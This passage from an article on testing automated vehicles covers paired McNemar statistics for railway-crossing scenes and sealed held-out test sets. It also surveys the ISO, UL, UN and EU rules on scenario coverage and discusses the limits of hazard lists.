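The system passes 30 times with lowered gates and 22 times with raised ones. McNemar's test ignores the 30 crossings where both runs had the same result, because they don't show which state is harder. That leaves 10 crossings, split 9 to 1. If the state of the gates made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ crossings on one side and $c$ on the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

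$$\frac{2}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k} = \frac{2\,(1+10)}{1024} \approx 2.1\%.$$

So chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the team had treated the results as 80 unrelated runs, the usual comparison of two percentages would have given about a 6% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, and the team might have dismissed the effect. Pairing helps because it sets aside the nine crossings that were hard in both states, which give no evidence for or against an effect of the gates.

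Each pair should come from a different crossing. A team that compares many features should expect some false alarms, since 20 features with no effect will on average produce one p-value below 0.05.

### Retest repairs on scenes the engineers haven't used

Engineers who repair a fault normally replay the scenes that revealed it, but the repaired system may pass those scenes and still fail at another crossing. A team can guard against this by preparing extra variants of the scenes and splitting them into two halves at random by site. The engineers can study one half freely, while a separate group keeps the other and reports only how many of its scenes the system passes.

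Once the engineers examine a failure from the sealed half, that scene and its site move to the open half, and the test group has to replace them. Even without seeing the sealed scenes, a developer who tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best sealed score will choose partly by luck. The final version should therefore also be tested on some scenes that none of the 20 has driven. Such results would suit California's demand for evidence before Waymo's cars return to the state's freeways.

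McNemar's test can also compare the software before and after a repair. Say the new version passes 12 sealed scenes that the old one failed, and fails 3 that the old one passed. If the repair had no overall effect, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 3.5%, so the repair probably helped overall. The 3 new failures still need an explanation, because one of them could be more dangerous than the 12 old ones together.

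### What the standards require

None of the main standards specifies how many training examples a situation, such as a railway crossing, needs. ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing coverage gaps. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor cars in use to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks that appear as the world changes. Developers have to decide what level of risk is acceptable and justify their choice.

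The ISO 3450x series deals with test scenarios. ISO 34503 covers how to describe operational design domains, and ISO 34504 covers how to sort scenarios into categories. The series also includes a framework for evaluating safety, which applies only to limited-access highways according to the scope printed in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. The framework therefore covers freeway entry but not railway crossings, which such highways don't have.

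ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used for training. Abrecht and colleagues say it was partly inspired by their catalogue of safety concerns, which includes insufficient coverage of the operational design domain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

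### What the United Nations rules add

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

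UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible and keep monitoring their cars after sale. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

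This approach has an advantage for coverage gaps, because a fixed list of tests would soon become training material, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April 2026 proposal for how to judge a manufacturer's coverage of scenarios. The Commission lists the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, and acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. A manufacturer could describe its tests in terms of all four without counting what was in the training data.

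Regulators know about some of the gaps. Working papers from September and October 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, include a British list of requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment. Japan proposed a review of whether end-to-end models need their own rules, because their errors are hard to trace to a cause. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage AI, including their data, as an alternative to technical tests of each product. Under that approach, an auditor could ask to see the count of railway crossings in a company's data.

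An authority may also run its own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Under another proposed explanation on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests could take place inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. For example, an examiner could place cones across a ramp to test whether the car detects that it can't continue.

The new rules don't cover Level 2 systems, including those involved in the documented railway failures of Teslas. Driver assistance has a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The US isn't bound to adopt the driverless rules either. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory starts its own national process and can decline to adopt a regulation if it explains why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on work zones, and plans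 to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

### What the EU rules add

The EU's own rules are more specific about manoeuvres. They apply to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on predefined routes and in car parks. The 2022 text has a minimum set of traffic scenarios, including freeway entry, where the car must match the speed of the traffic, signal, and meet the requirements for lane changes. The freeway scenario doesn't mention closed ramps, although a general clause requires the car to respond to roadworks. Railway crossings appear only in the example table of signs and signals, not in the minimum set, so a manufacturer must derive that scenario from its operational design domain.

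The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. The changes include provisions for automated valet parking and remove the limit on the number of such vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

Testing alone can't settle whether a car is safe. A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure directly, or more than 3,400 years of continuous driving by one car. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on smaller pieces of evidence. The approval form has an entry for the uncertainty of the results, which would be a good place to state how many independent sites support each claim.

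### Whether a list can contain the unknown

A critic can object that the procedure is circular, because it tests only situations somebody thought to list, and coverage gaps are dangerous because nobody thought of them. Abrecht and colleagues support part of this objection, since they consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of an operational design domain. A company that passes all its listed tests may also become too confident about situations it didn't list.

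The failures on public roads involved coned-off lanes, ramp closure signs, school buses, police officers, flooded roads and railway gates. All were known hazards long before automated cars existed, and most have their own rules in traffic law. A team working from a driver's handbook would have listed nearly all of them.

This reply has two weaknesses. Witnesses and regulators report failures they can name, so the public record probably underrepresents strange ones. Also, Waymo had already named construction as a hazard when its freeway service opened, but its cars still failed at particular closures. Ticking "construction" off a list therefore proves little about how a car will handle a given closure, which is a reason to use more variants and sealed tests.

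A list of known hazards can't prove a system safe, but those hazards are still worth testing. To find hazards missing from the list, it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for unscripted driving under human supervision and for searching the recordings with novelty scores and model disagreement.

Each surprise can then improve many tests at once. For example, because a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer, testers could add "signal briefly hidden" to the crossing table as a yes-or-no feature. That doubles the table to 540 combinations, but 15 tests can still cover every pair.
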